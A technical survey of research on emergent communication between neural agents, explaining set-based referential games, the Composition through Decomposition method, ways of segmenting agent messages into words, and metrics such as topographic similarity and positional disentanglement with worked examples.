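| **Shapes, concept** | 88% | 75% | 2.4 | 0.66 |
| **Birds, reference** | 93% | 89% | 5.9 | 0.05 |
| **Birds, set reference** | 89% | 78% | 5.2 | 0.17 |
| **Birds, concept** | 88% | 73% | 4.1 | 0.26 |

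An uncertainty of 7.3 bits is equivalent to choosing freely among about 160 messages for the same concept, and 2.4 bits to choosing among about five. Using sets therefore made the language much more consistent, but the task was harder and accuracy was lower.

The reference game with shapes had only 30 concepts, because a single object can't represent "blue" or "red or white". This could make the comparison unfair, but Mu and Goodman also tested agents in games they hadn't trained for. In the reference game, agents trained on the concept game had a match of 0.60, compared with 0.04 for agents trained on the reference game itself. Agents trained on the reference game scored 50 to 56 per cent when describing sets, even with the 30 familiar concepts, so what they described in one object did not carry over to other members of the concept.

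Most of the gain with shapes seems to come from describing several targets rather than from the agents seeing different images. Agents trained on the set reference game, where they saw the same images as each other, reached 90 per cent in the concept game. When there was only one target, giving the agents different images made the language more systematic for birds but not for shapes. Adding targets helped with both birds and shapes.

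The agents still only partly developed reusable words. In the concept game, the usual message for a red triangle was *deeee*. One sender built its message for "yellow triangle" from symbols it used for "yellow" and for "triangle", but its message for "green triangle" shared symbols with "green" and none with "triangle". Mu and Goodman also developed a measure of how regular such combinations are.

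### One concept at a time, then phrases

In *CTD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) base a training method, Composition through Decomposition, on the idea of describing sets. The agents learn words for single concepts before they have to combine them. The method first appeared in a 2025 conference paper by the same authors.

In the first step, called Decompose, all targets share exactly one concept. For "blue", the sender might see a blue circle, a blue square and 18 other blue objects. It averages their vectors and replaces the average with the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of vectors that it learns during training and uses as words. The receiver gets this word and has to find one blue object among 20 others.

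Training lowers the sum of two losses, one for the receiver's errors and one for the distance between *z* and the chosen word *w*:

‖sg[z] − w‖² + ‖z − sg[w]‖².

The notation sg means that the program treats a vector as fixed when it computes the gradient, so the first term moves the word towards the sender's vector, and the second moves the sender's vector towards the word. For example, if *z* is (0.9, 0.2) and the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), the squared distances are 0.05 and 1.45, so the sender uses the first word. The codebook loss is then 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. Over many rounds, the vectors for blue things should gather around one word.

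In the second step, Compose, the targets share a phrase, such as "blue triangle". The sender sends the two nearest words from the codebook together, in no particular order. For a phrase of four concepts, it sends the nearest four. The test phrases are all new combinations of concepts that occur in the training data.

The two words nearest to the sender's vector for a blue triangle would be "blue" and "triangle" if each concept had its own direction in the vector space. Suppose these directions are at right angles, each word's vector is one unit long, and the vector for a blue triangle is the sum of the vectors for "blue" and "triangle". Its squared distance is then 1 from each of these two words and 3 from any other. Real vectors are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly, but Carmeli and colleagues found that the words were well separated in one of their trained codebooks.

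### Results on five datasets

Each cell in the table gives accuracy first and concept matching second, both in per cent, for phrases that did not occur in training. Concept matching pairs each word with at most one concept to maximize agreement, and reports the share of cases that agree. Guessing is about 5 per cent accurate.

| Dataset | Input | Concepts per phrase | Without the first step | First step only | Both steps |
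| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Thing** | attribute lists | 5 | 25 / 25 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| **Shape** | images of single objects | 4 | 26 / 47 | 81 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
| **MNIST** | pairs of handwritten digits | 2 | 41 / 58 | 89 / 96 | 81 / 95 |
| **COCO** | photographs | 2 | 63 / 58 | not reported | 65 / 64 |
| **QR codes** | images of QR codes | 5 | 98 / 17 | 48 / 52 | 95 / 17 |

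The result for Shape matters most for predicates. The agents started from pixels and had to describe an object's shape, colour and two coordinates, for example a yellow square at the left and halfway up. With the first step alone, they had never practised combining words, but they still found the right object in 81 per cent of rounds, and every word matched one concept.

The other datasets are weaker evidence. Scores on Thing are perfect, but its inputs are lists of attributes, so the input already contains the grouping. The concepts in MNIST are digits, and those in COCO are kinds of object. A COCO message such as "cat banana" names two things in a photograph but no property of either.

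The photographs were also the hardest case. The first step barely helped, perhaps because pictures of single objects look different from pictures with two or three. In a variant of the second step where the sender saw only one photograph instead of 20, accuracy rose from 65 to 92 per cent, but concept matching fell from 64 to 36. As in Mu and Goodman's games, a single image was easier to describe, but the agents used words less consistently.

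Agents can learn to describe new combinations in Thing without first learning single concepts. Those that sent ordinary symbols, trained with the Gumbel method and no codebook, reached 99 per cent accuracy without this first step. Their concept matching was only 23 per cent, so they succeeded on new phrases without having a word for each concept. Agents with a codebook did need the first step, which raised their accuracy from 25 to 100 per cent and made their words consistent. The advantage of the first step is clearer on Shape, where the two alternatives to the codebook reached only 23 and 41 per cent without the first step.

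### The QR codes

Carmeli and colleagues included the QR codes as a control. Each one encodes the five words that describe an object in Thing, such as "circle red massive classic ceramic". This information is compositional, but the image is not, because changing one word changes the whole pattern.

After both steps, the agents picked the right code in 95 per cent of rounds, but concept matching was only 17 per cent. For the ceramic object above, the sender used words 37, 1, 32, 43 and 38. When "leather" replaced "ceramic", it used 13, 27, 25, 34 and 36, changing all five words for a change in one concept. High accuracy on new phrases is therefore poor evidence that the words are reusable.

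In a version of the game where the sender also saw images that did not fit the concept, agents trained on single concepts reached 93 per cent accuracy and 89 per cent concept matching when the images were QR codes. The designers' grouping of the codes was enough for the agents to develop a word for "triangle", even though no triangle was visible in them. The agents may have memorised many of the codes, because the training rounds contained about 600,000 target images and there are only 100,000 possible codes.

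### How much the designers provided

In Composition through Decomposition, Carmeli and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle, a program with access to the true labels, groups the images. If it had grouped red boxes with blue spheres, the agents would probably have learned a word for that combination. Kuciński and colleagues saw something similar when they built arbitrary mixtures of colour and shape into the receiver's loss.

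The designers also set the number of words equal to the number of concepts. With 15 words for ten digits, one version of the codebook used only four words and reached 34 per cent accuracy in the first step. Another version kept its accuracy but developed synonyms, which lowered concept matching to 84 per cent. Message length equalled the number of concepts in a phrase, and accuracy and concept matching both fell when the two numbers differed. Carmeli and colleagues suggest finding the best length by trial on separate data, but this works only if all phrases are equally long.

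The messages have two further limits. The sender can't use a word twice, so it has no proper way to describe the number 11. It also sends the full vector for each word instead of an arbitrary symbol, so the receiver gets some of the word's content along with the message.

The method is thus good evidence that agents can combine words they already have, but weak evidence that they can discover which properties are worth naming. Choi and colleagues' messier language is stronger evidence of discovery. The designers used labels to balance the rounds and to mark whether two objects were the same, but never told the agents that a red box and a red sphere had anything in common. In Baroni's pantry sketch, a classifier would similarly tag the photographs by colour to help the designers choose the stock, but the agents would still have to notice the differences themselves.

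Carmeli and colleagues call learning without the oracle an essential next step. *A compressive-expressive communication framework for compositional representations*, also from 2025, uses no labels and combines a reconstruction game with iterated learning. Agents could also learn the grouping from the consequences of their actions. Rotten tomatoes and rotten mozzarella look nothing alike, but a reward for throwing both away would give the agents a reason to group them together. None of these experiments includes such a task.

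## Finding the words inside a message

Suppose an agent sends "baama" when it sees a red triangle. As Baroni points out, "baa" might mean red and "ma" triangle, or the whole string might be a single label. We can't tell which from one message. The first reading seems more likely if the agent sends "baabu" for a red square, and the second if it sends "kimmo". But to compare messages this way, we have to know where to split them.

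Many experiments avoid the problem by treating every symbol as a word. This may be reasonable when the sender has enough symbols to give each colour and each shape its own. But with a small alphabet and longer messages, the symbols may be more like letters. Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, give the example of "apple", which refers to a round red fruit although none of its letters do. If we counted letters as symbols, English would not even be naïvely compositional, because the "b" in "big" has no meaning in common with the "b" in "rabbit".

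### Cutting where the next letter is hard to guess

Here is a complete hypothetical code that contains "baama":

| | triangle | square | circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **red** | baama | baabu | baaku |
| **green** | kubma | kubbu | kubku |
| **blue** | mukma | mukbu | mukku |

In the 1950s, the linguist Zellig Harris proposed finding boundaries by counting how many different sounds could follow each beginning of a sentence and putting a boundary where the count peaked, as *An Efficient, Probabilistically Sound Algorithm for Segmentation and Word Discovery* explains. *On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages* (Ueda, 2023) illustrates the idea with the word "natural". Almost any letter can follow "n", few can follow "nat", and only "l" can follow "natura". Once the word is complete, the next letter is hard to guess again.

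The modern version measures uncertainty by entropy. For a string s, it is

h(s) = −Σ P(a | s) log₂ P(a | s),

where P(a | s) is the probability that the letter a comes next, and the sum runs over all letters. In the code above, the first letter is *b*, *k* or *m* with equal probability, so the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. After "b" the next letter is always *a*, and after "ba" it is *a* again, so the uncertainty is zero. After "baa" it returns to 1.58 bits, because *m*, *b* or *k* can follow. After "baam" it is zero. The rise comes after the third letter, so the test cuts "baama" into "baa" and "ma".

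Harris's test uses only the messages, not the objects they describe. Suppose we reassigned the nine messages so that each half appeared once with every colour and once with every shape. "Baa" would no longer mean red, or anything else by itself, but the test would still split the messages in the same places. The test can therefore find recurring pieces even in a code that has no words for colours or shapes.

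For this reason, Ueda did not take the pieces at face value. In the neural codes, uncertainty about the next symbol fell over the course of a message on average but rose at some points, as it does in human languages. Ueda then checked three things that should hold if the pieces were words for attribute values:

- Messages should have more boundaries when objects have more attributes.
- The code should have more distinct pieces when attributes have more values.
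- Topographic similarity, the extent to which similar objects get similar messages, should be higher when we compare messages piece by piece than when we compare them symbol by symbol.

The codes failed all three tests, and Ueda concluded that the pieces were probably not meaningful.

Ueda and Taniguchi suspected the training objective. They showed that the usual one implicitly treats all possible messages as equally likely. With eight usable symbols and a limit of 32 places, seven out of eight possible messages have the maximum length, so this is a strange assumption about a language. They gave the receiver a model that learns to predict the sender's messages, and trained the agents to maximise

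log R(x | m) + β log P(m) + βH.

R(x | m) is the probability that the receiver assigns to the right object x after message m, P(m) is the probability it assigned to the message itself, and H measures how much the sender varies its messages for the same object. The weight β rises to 1 during training. The middle term penalises surprising messages, but the receiver can't learn anything about the object from a message it could have predicted completely. Ueda and Taniguchi suggest that the best compromise is a message that is surprising about once per attribute and predictable the rest of the time. They admit that this doesn't fully explain why the surprises come in bursts rather than evenly.

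They tested the new objective in five worlds of 4,096 objects each, ranging from two attributes with 64 values each to 12 attributes with two values each. The codes now passed the first two tests but still failed the third. Topographic similarity rose at both levels, but more for symbols than for pieces, perhaps because the same word had several spellings. This failure matters more than the two successes because only the third test compares the pieces with the messages' meanings. The first two tests are also hard to separate, because the worlds with more attributes always had fewer values per attribute.

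### Looking for a grammar

Van der Wal, de Boer and colleagues (2020), in *The Grammar of Emergent Languages*, also analysed messages without using their meanings. They used programs designed to discover the grammar of human languages from raw text. The first step groups neighbouring symbols, and the second gives the same label to groups that behave alike. The result is a set of rules, such as "a message consists of an A followed by a B".

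The agents had played a referential game with small pictures of coloured shapes, and succeeded in at least 95 per cent of rounds. A good grammar should cover new messages from the same code but reject random strings:

| Maximum length | Symbols available | New messages covered | Random strings covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **3 or 5** | 6, 13 or 27 | 100% | 100% |
| **10** | 6 | 100% | 78% |
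| **10** | 13 | 98% | 3% |
| **10** | 27 | 96% | 1% |

The grammars for the short messages showed little structure beyond a string of symbols. The longer codes with 13 or 27 symbols had some structure, but almost every symbol formed its own class, so the programs found nothing like nouns and adjectives. They did find recurring groups of symbols. With 13 symbols, there were about 79 different groups, compared with 169 in random messages and 137 when van der Wal and colleagues shuffled the symbols in the real messages. With 27 symbols, the difference from shuffled messages was not statistically significant.

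Van der Wal and colleagues tentatively suggest that the symbols are letters and the groups are words. This fits the results, but a recurring group could be meaningless, as "baa" was after we reassigned the messages. To rule that out, a method has to take into account what each message describes.

### Matching pieces with meanings

Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, use this information. A morpheme is the smallest meaningful piece of a language, so "eaten" has two, "eat" and "-en". Baroni notes that "morpheme" would be a more accurate term than "word" for what agents need. The algorithm, CSAR, is named after its four steps:

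1. **Count.** List every unbroken string of symbols in the messages and every combination of elements in their meanings. Count how often each string occurs together with each meaning.
2. **Select.** Choose the pair with the most mutual information, which measures how much the presence of one tells us about the presence of the other.
3. **Ablate.** Remove the string and the meaning wherever they occur together.
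4. **Repeat** with what is left.

The mutual information of a string F and a meaning M is

I(F; M) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where x is whether the string is present, y is whether the meaning is present, and the sum covers all four cases. In the code above, "baa" and red are both present in three of the nine messages and both absent in the other six. This gives 1/3 × log₂ 3 + 2/3 × log₂ 1.5, or about 0.92 bits. Some other candidates do worse:

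| String | Meaning | Messages with the string | Messages with the meaning | Messages with both | Mutual information (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **baa** | red | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.92 |
| **aa** | red | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.92 |
| **ma** | triangle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.92 |
| **baama** | red triangle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| **ku** | circle | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.38 |
| **m** | triangle | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.38 |
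| **u** | circle | 8 | 3 | 3 | 0.07 |

"Baama" always means "red triangle", but it scores lower than "baa" because it accounts for only one message. Single letters score low because they occur in too many words.

When candidates are tied, the algorithm picks the longer string, so it chooses "baa" over "aa". It selects "baa" for red, "kub" for green and "muk" for blue. Removing these leaves "ma", "bu" and "ku", the words for shapes. It then selects "ma" for triangle and "bu" for square. "Ku" had a low score at the start because it also occurs in "kub". Once "kub" is removed, only messages about circles still contain "ku", but the algorithm never raises a pair's score, to avoid chance matches in later rounds. It therefore selects "ku" for circle last, when no other pair scores higher, and has then found all six words.

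If we reassign the messages as before, "baa" and red share no information. The best remaining candidates are whole messages, with 0.50 bits each, and the algorithm returns nine labels. So it can distinguish two codes that give the same result on Harris's test.

Boldt and Mortensen tested the algorithm on artificial languages for which they knew the right answer. They made some of these harder by adding synonyms, ambiguous words or meaningless symbols. They used a score that combines the share of the algorithm's morphemes that are right with the share of true morphemes that it finds. For exact matches, the algorithm scored 0.79, compared with 0.38 for the best alternative, a method from machine translation. It did worse with few messages or overlapping words. It also can't undo an early mistake. In a test on English words, for example, it paired a final "s" with "boy", probably because it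 had already used up part of the real word.

### What the neural codes contain

Boldt and Mortensen then applied the algorithm to five neural codes. Two came from games with attribute vectors and three from Mu and Goodman's games with coloured shapes:

| Game | Words found | Symbols per word | Meanings per word | Topographic similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Four attributes with four values** | 223 | 3.07 | 1.37 | 0.35 |
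| **Eight yes-or-no attributes** | 156 | 2.08 | 1.55 | 0.39 |
| **Shapes, one target** | 1,124 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| **Shapes, a set of targets** | 396 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| **Shapes, agents see different sets** | 351 | 1.89 | 1.43 | 0.17 |

The averages give more weight to words that account for more messages. In all five codes the average word had more than one symbol, so treating each symbol as a word would have been a mistake.

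The number of meanings per word should be 1 if each word names one colour or shape, and higher if words are labels for whole situations. Boldt and Mortensen take the values close to 1 as a sign of some compositionality. They expected codes with fewer meanings per word to have higher topographic similarity, but found no obvious correlation. The code with the fewest meanings per word had the lowest topographic similarity. They suggest that some symbols might have only partial meanings, and caution that five codes are too few for firm conclusions.

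In the game with one target, the list of words suggests a simpler explanation. The algorithm paired symbol 29 separately with ellipse, grey, green, rectangle, triangle and white. Each pair counts as a word with one meaning, which keeps the average number of meanings per word low, but a receiver could hardly tell from symbol 29 what the sender saw. The spread of strings for a given meaning was 2.99 bits, equivalent to choosing with equal probability among about eight strings. A low number of meanings per word is therefore good evidence of reusable words only if each string also keeps the same meaning.

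The number of words also supports this. Sixteen would be enough for four attributes with four values each, but the algorithm found 223, including long strings that stand for three or four values together. The agents aren't penalized for having several words for one thing, but an ambiguous word can make them lose the round. Consistent with this, Boldt and Mortensen found more synonymy than ambiguity in all five codes.

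In the code from the last game, "not grey" was *3 6*, "not blue" was *7 7* and "not yellow" was *4 5*. These strings have no symbol in common, so at least for these three meanings, the agents seem to have learned separate labels rather than a reusable word for "not".

### Joined, interleaved and fused words

The algorithm considers only unbroken strings, but words don't have to be unbroken. "Played" joins "play" and "-ed" end to end, but in "sang" the vowel that marks the past tense interrupts the consonants of "sing". A language can also fuse several meanings into one piece, as in the Spanish ending *-amos*, which indicates first person, plural and present tense.

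In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, Gilberti, Storks and Dai examine all three possibilities. They first tested two ways of cutting messages into pieces, Harris's test and byte-pair encoding, on codes they had written themselves. Byte-pair encoding repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring units into a new unit. They then divided how consistently the resulting pieces matched single attributes by how consistently individual symbols did. A ratio above 1 should mean that the pieces are meaningful.

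For a code that joined its words end to end, the ratios were 4.9 with Harris's test and 7.8 with byte-pair encoding. For a code that interleaved the same kind of words, as in *ahxbiycjz* for *abc*, *hij* and *xyz*, they were 0.5 and 0.8. Both codes were perfectly regular, and neural receivers learned them equally fast, so there is no obvious reason why networks would develop the kind of code that our methods can split into words. The same problem arises with human languages. At least one of the two methods found meaningful pieces in up to 76 per cent of samples of Spanish verbs, but only in up to 8 per cent of samples of Arabic verbs, which often interleave a root with a vowel pattern.

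A high ratio is also weak evidence by itself, because random codes scored 3.4 and 8.3. Gilberti and colleagues attribute these scores to the measure being too sensitive to noise.

The neural agents sent messages nine symbols long, using an alphabet of eight. In one world, the first attribute had 42 values, like the roots of verbs, and the other two had two and three, like tense and person. Some of the resulting codes were close to joined and others close to interleaved. Gilberti and colleagues then added a penalty for placing two even-numbered or two odd-numbered symbols next to each other, to imitate sounds that are hard to pronounce together. With the penalty, byte-pair encoding split messages into 2.3 pieces on average instead of 3.3, which suggests longer unbroken words. In one code, for example, *bebe* appeared in the messages for a particular root.

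They interpret this as evidence that ease of pronunciation favours joined words, but acknowledge another possible explanation, that the penalty makes messages more predictable and therefore easier to compress, whatever they mean. Without the penalty there are 8⁹, or about 134 million, possible messages. If odd and even symbols strictly alternate, there are only 8 × 4⁸, or about 524,000, so the same strings are more likely to recur by chance. This alternative is a serious one because only three of the seven successful codes in this world had a ratio above 1.

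To look for fusion, Gilberti and colleagues treated two attributes as one and checked whether topographic similarity rose. In six of eight codes, the two small attributes were the best pair to combine. A code with separate words for all three attributes needs 42 + 2 + 3 = 47 entries. Fusing the two small attributes raises this only to 42 + 6 = 48, but fusing the 42 roots with the three-valued attribute raises it to 126 + 2 = 128. But combining even the best pair left the average similarity almost unchanged, so the result indicates which attributes are most likely to fuse without clearly showing that they did. If this pattern carries over to objects with properties, agents that know many animals and few properties would be more likely to have one word for "big and wet" than one for "big rat".

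### Rules for fixed positions

Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) use a stricter method in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*. Their program collects all messages about objects that share a property, such as being red, and looks for positions where all these messages have the same symbol. It treats several such positions as one pattern and ignores positions where the symbol never changes in the whole code.

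All red messages in the "baama" code have *b*, *a*, *a* in the first three places, so the program would find the rule. It would find nothing if the sender sometimes put the shape first, and one irregular red message could hide part of the rule. To limit this problem, Vanderplaetse and colleagues left out any message that a sender used less than 15 per cent of the time for a given combination.

They tested the program on senders that had seen pictures of two shapes, such as a filled circle to the top left of a cross. One group of senders used ten-symbol messages in which seven positions never changed and the other three gave some information about the shapes. When both shapes were filled but different, for example, all three positions contained symbol 10. None of the rules concerned the position of one shape relative to the other, so these agents had no detectable word for "above" or "beside".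 Their receivers picked the right picture only 24 per cent of the time.

The program found the pattern for "both filled" only because Vanderplaetse and colleagues had put that property on its list. In messages about photographs of people, animals and round objects, it found between 12 and 25 rules per sender, but a sender with more rules did not necessarily have more reusable words. In one sender's code, each rule used all the positions that varied and stood for a single value, such as "skateboarding". Vanderplaetse and colleagues describe this code as largely holistic, although receivers were right about 94 per cent of the time.

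### What each method needs to know

| Method | Needed in advance | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Harris's test** | messages and a threshold for the rise in uncertainty | whether the pieces mean anything; interleaved words |
| **Byte-pair encoding** | messages and a limit on the number of pieces | whether the pieces mean anything; interleaved words |
| **Grammar induction** | messages | whether the groups mean anything |
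| **Morpheme induction** | messages and a list of the elements in each meaning | interleaved words; relations between elements |
| **Rule detection** | messages and a list of the properties of each object | words that change position; rules with exceptions |

The last two methods can find a word for "rotten" only if someone has already marked which objects are rotten. If the agents grouped objects in a way nobody had listed, their word for that group could look like several unrelated words or like noise. Bosc and Vincent test whether two messages about single entities can together replace one message about both. This avoids cutting up messages, but it still requires knowing which entities a message is about.

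## Scores for whether a message is built from parts

A list of words, such as morpheme induction produces, shows how a single code works. To compare hundreds of codes, or to follow one through training, researchers usually reduce each code's structure to a number. All the scores below require the messages and a description of what each message is about, and most also require the experimenter's list of attributes.

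The five codes for rats, cats and apples make good test cases because we know how each one works. A uses separate words in a fixed order, B reuses three symbols in a fixed order, and C uses A's words in either order. D encodes a difference and a sum, and E consists of arbitrary labels. A good score should rank A, B and C above E, but where D should rank depends on what we mean by compositionality.

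### Similar messages for similar situations

The most common score is topographic similarity. Peters and colleagues trace it to Brighton and Kirby's work on language evolution, and credit Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues with first applying it to neural agents. It is

ρ(d(x_i, x_j), d′(m_i, m_j)) over all pairs i, j,

where d is the distance between two inputs, d′ is the distance between their messages, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the two distances put the pairs in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. For d, we can count the attributes that differ. For d′, most studies use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one message into the other.

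Nine situations make 36 pairs. In 18 of them, the two situations share an object or a property, as "rat big" and "rat eaten" do, and in the other 18 they share neither. Two different two-symbol messages are either one or two edits apart.

| | Similar pairs one edit apart | Dissimilar pairs one edit apart | Topographic similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 1 |
| **B** | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 1 |
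| **C** | half | 0 of 18 | 0.58 |
| **D** | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 | −1 |
| **E** | 9 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 0 |

Since each distance has only two possible values here, the rank correlation simplifies to

(ps − qr) / √((p + q)(r + s)(p + r)(q + s)),

where p and q are the numbers of similar pairs one and two edits apart, and r and s are the same for dissimilar pairs. In C, "rat big" and "rat eaten" are one edit apart as *k x* and *k y* but two edits apart as *k x* and *y k*. If the sender uses both orders equally often for every situation, half of the similar pairs have the same order, so the score is

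(9 × 18 − 9 × 0) / √(18 × 18 × 9 × 27) ≈ 0.58.

D scores −1 because changing only the object changes both the difference and the sum, while changing the object and the property together always leaves one of the two unchanged. The score is this extreme because the world is small. With n values per attribute, where n is odd, D would score −2/(n − 1). With the 31 values that Kharitonov and Baroni used, that is about −0.07, which is hard to distinguish from the score of arbitrary labels.

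E happens to score exactly 0, the average for arbitrary labels. But randomly shuffling the nine messages gives scores with a standard deviation of about 0.19, so a score of 0.2 in such a small world is almost no evidence of structure.

*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) calls topographic similarity a heuristic, and a reasonable one because simple functions from messages to meanings tend to preserve the structure of the messages. D is an exception because its rule takes two lines to write down but scrambles the distances.

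### One attribute per position or per symbol

Topographic similarity doesn't show how a code combines its parts. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* therefore introduced two more specific scores. Positional disentanglement measures how far each position in the message encodes one attribute only:

(1/L) Σ_j [I(s_j; a₁) − I(s_j; a₂)] / H(s_j).

Here L is the length of the messages, s_j is the symbol in position j, and H is its entropy. I is mutual information, a₁ is the attribute that has the highest mutual information with s_j, and a₂ is the attribute with the second highest. The score leaves out positions where the symbol never changes.

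In A and B, the first symbol has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. It carries 1.58 bits of information about the object and none about the property, so the first position scores 1. The second position also scores 1, with the roles of object and property reversed.

In C, any of the six words can come first, so the entropy is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. If we know the object is a rat, the first symbol is *k* half the time and *x*, *y* or *z* a sixth of the time each, so the entropy falls to 1.79 bits. The symbol therefore gives 0.79 bits about the object. By the same calculation, it gives 0.79 bits about the property, so the difference is zero and C scores 0. D also scores 0, because neither of its symbols gives any information about the object alone or the property alone.

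Bag-of-symbols disentanglement ignores order. It replaces s_j in the formula with the number of times a given symbol occurs in the message, and averages over symbols instead of positions. A and C both score 1, since whether *k* occurs depends only on whether the object is a rat. B scores 0 because each symbol's count gives as much information about the object as about the property. For example, the symbol 0 occurs twice in "rat big", once in each of the other messages about rats or big things, and nowhere else, so its count gives 0.47 bits of information about each.

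Bailey and colleagues describe two related scores. Context independence, which Bogin and colleagues proposed in 2018, takes each concept c and finds the symbol s_c that most reliably indicates it. The score is the average of

p(s_c | c) × p(c | s_c)

over all concepts. In B, the symbol for "rat" is 0. All three messages about rats contain a 0, but only three of the five messages with a 0 are about rats, so the product is 1 × 3/5 = 0.6.

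Residual entropy, from Resnick and colleagues, divides the positions among the attributes and measures how much uncertainty about each attribute remains:

(1/N) Σ_i H(A_i | m[p_i]) / H(A_i).

N is the number of attributes, and m[p_i] is the symbols in the positions assigned to attribute A_i. The score uses the division of positions that leaves the least uncertainty, and 0 is the best result. In C, whichever position we assign to the object contains the word for the property half the time, so half the uncertainty remains.

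The table gives all five scores, assuming one position per attribute for residual entropy:

| | **A** | **B** | **C** | **D** | **E** |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Topographic similarity** | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | −1 | 0 |
| **Positional disentanglement** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| **Bag-of-symbols disentanglement** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| **Context independence** | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
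| **Residual entropy (lower is better)** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |

Each disentanglement score is lower for one of the good codes than for E's arbitrary labels. A low value on either score is therefore weak evidence against reusable words, since the agents may be using order in a way the score does not measure. Taking the higher of the two scores would identify A, B and C correctly.

### How the scores behave on larger codes

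*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* also scored three small artificial codes for two attributes with four values each:

| | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement | Bag-of-symbols disentanglement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Two symbols for one attribute, then one for the other** | 0.82 | 1 | 0.42 |
| **Mostly positional, with exceptions** | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
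| **Separate symbols for the two attributes, in varying places** | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1 |

The last two codes have the same topographic similarity but work differently. The first of these is perfectly regular but scores below 1 because it uses two symbols for one attribute. When that attribute changes, one or both symbols may change, although the change in meaning counts as 1 either way.

In trained agents, the three scores agreed only weakly. Across all successful runs, the correlation was 0.08 between topographic similarity and positional disentanglement, 0.38 between topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement, and 0.31 between the two kinds of disentanglement. Topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement fell as the number of possible messages grew. This makes experiments harder to compare, since a difference in scores may come from the vocabulary size or message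 length the designers chose.

A fairly orderly code can get a middling score. One pair of agents used messages of three symbols to describe two attributes with 100 values each, and had a positional disentanglement of 0.70. When the researchers kept only the third symbol and shuffled the others among messages, the receiver still got the first attribute right 89 per cent of the time. With only the second symbol intact, it got the second attribute right 68 per cent of the time. The first symbol was almost useless alone, but adding it to either of the others raised accuracy on the relevant attribute to 100 per cent. These agents had something close to one word per attribute, plus a symbol that resolved ambiguities.

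### Rebuilding messages from their parts

Instead of assuming a particular kind of order, we can try to rebuild the messages from parts and measure how well this works. Tree reconstruction error, which Andreas proposed in 2019, does this with vectors. It gives each concept c a vector φ_c and combines the vectors with an operation ∘:

f̂(c) = φ_c for a single concept,
f̂((a, b)) = f̂(a) ∘ f̂(b) for a combination.

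A program adjusts the vectors to bring f̂ as close as possible to the real messages, and the remaining average distance is the error.

B is easy to rebuild if ∘ is addition. We can write its message *0 1* for "rat eaten" as 1 0 0 0 1 0, using three numbers for each symbol. If the vector for "rat" is 1 0 0 0 0 0 and the vector for "eaten" is 0 0 0 0 1 0, their sum is this message. B uses the same symbols for objects and properties, but this doesn't matter because object vectors can use the first three places and property vectors the last three. C does worse because nothing in "rat eaten" determines which word comes first, so the best prediction gives the two orders even odds.

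The choice of ∘ matters because addition can't rebuild D, although D follows a rule. With addition, the program adds a score from the object and a score from the property for each possible first symbol, then picks the symbol with the highest total. The right first symbol is 0 for "rat big", "cat eaten" and "apple near", and 1 for "cat big", "apple eaten" and "rat near". Each of these groups contains every object once and every property once, so symbol 0's totals add up to the same sum in both groups, and so do symbol 1's. The program can get the whole first group right only if symbol 0 has the larger sum, and the whole second group right only if symbol 1 does. No choice of vectors can satisfy both conditions.

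### Reconstruction with AND, OR and NOT

Tree reconstruction error has to invent the vectors for "red" and "triangle" if agents only ever describe whole objects. In Mu and Goodman's games with sets of objects, agents also send messages about "red" or "triangle" alone. The two researchers used these messages for a method they call approximate compositional reconstruction. For a single concept c, a small language model learns the distribution p̂_c(m) of the sender's messages. For a concept formed by an operation ω, which can be AND, OR or NOT, the distribution is

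p̂(m | ω(c₁, …, c_n)) = E[p̂_ω(m | m̂₁, …, m̂_n)],

where each m̂_i is a message drawn from the distribution for c_i.

To learn AND, for instance, the program samples a message for "red" and one for "triangle", and trains a network to turn these into the sender's message for "red triangle". The network can rearrange or replace symbols, so the method doesn't assume that the agents have a word for "and" or that they keep the words for "red" and "triangle" intact when combining them.

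Mu and Goodman held out 20 per cent of the concepts formed with AND or OR, produced messages for them by this method and gave the messages to the real receiver:

| Source of the message | Accuracy, set reference game | Accuracy, concept game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The real sender** | 86% | 84% |
| **Reconstruction** | 65% | 70% |
| **The sender's messages for the most similar concept** | 56% | 56% |
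| **Random messages from the sender** | 50% | 50% |

The reconstructed messages worked better than messages for a similar concept, so the codes do have some structure that applies to new combinations. But the reconstructed messages worked much worse than the sender's own. Mu and Goodman acknowledge that the method may have missed the right rule, or that the code may not have one. A message's resemblance to the sender's own was a poor guide to how well it worked. In the set reference game, the reconstructed messages scored 91 out of 100 for overlap in single symbols with the sender's messages, compared with 88 for messages about the most similar concept.

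The method is more informative than a single number because it tests each operation separately. A code could have a regular way of expressing AND but none for NOT, and a score averaged over all concepts would not show the difference.

### Testing the scores on languages with known structure

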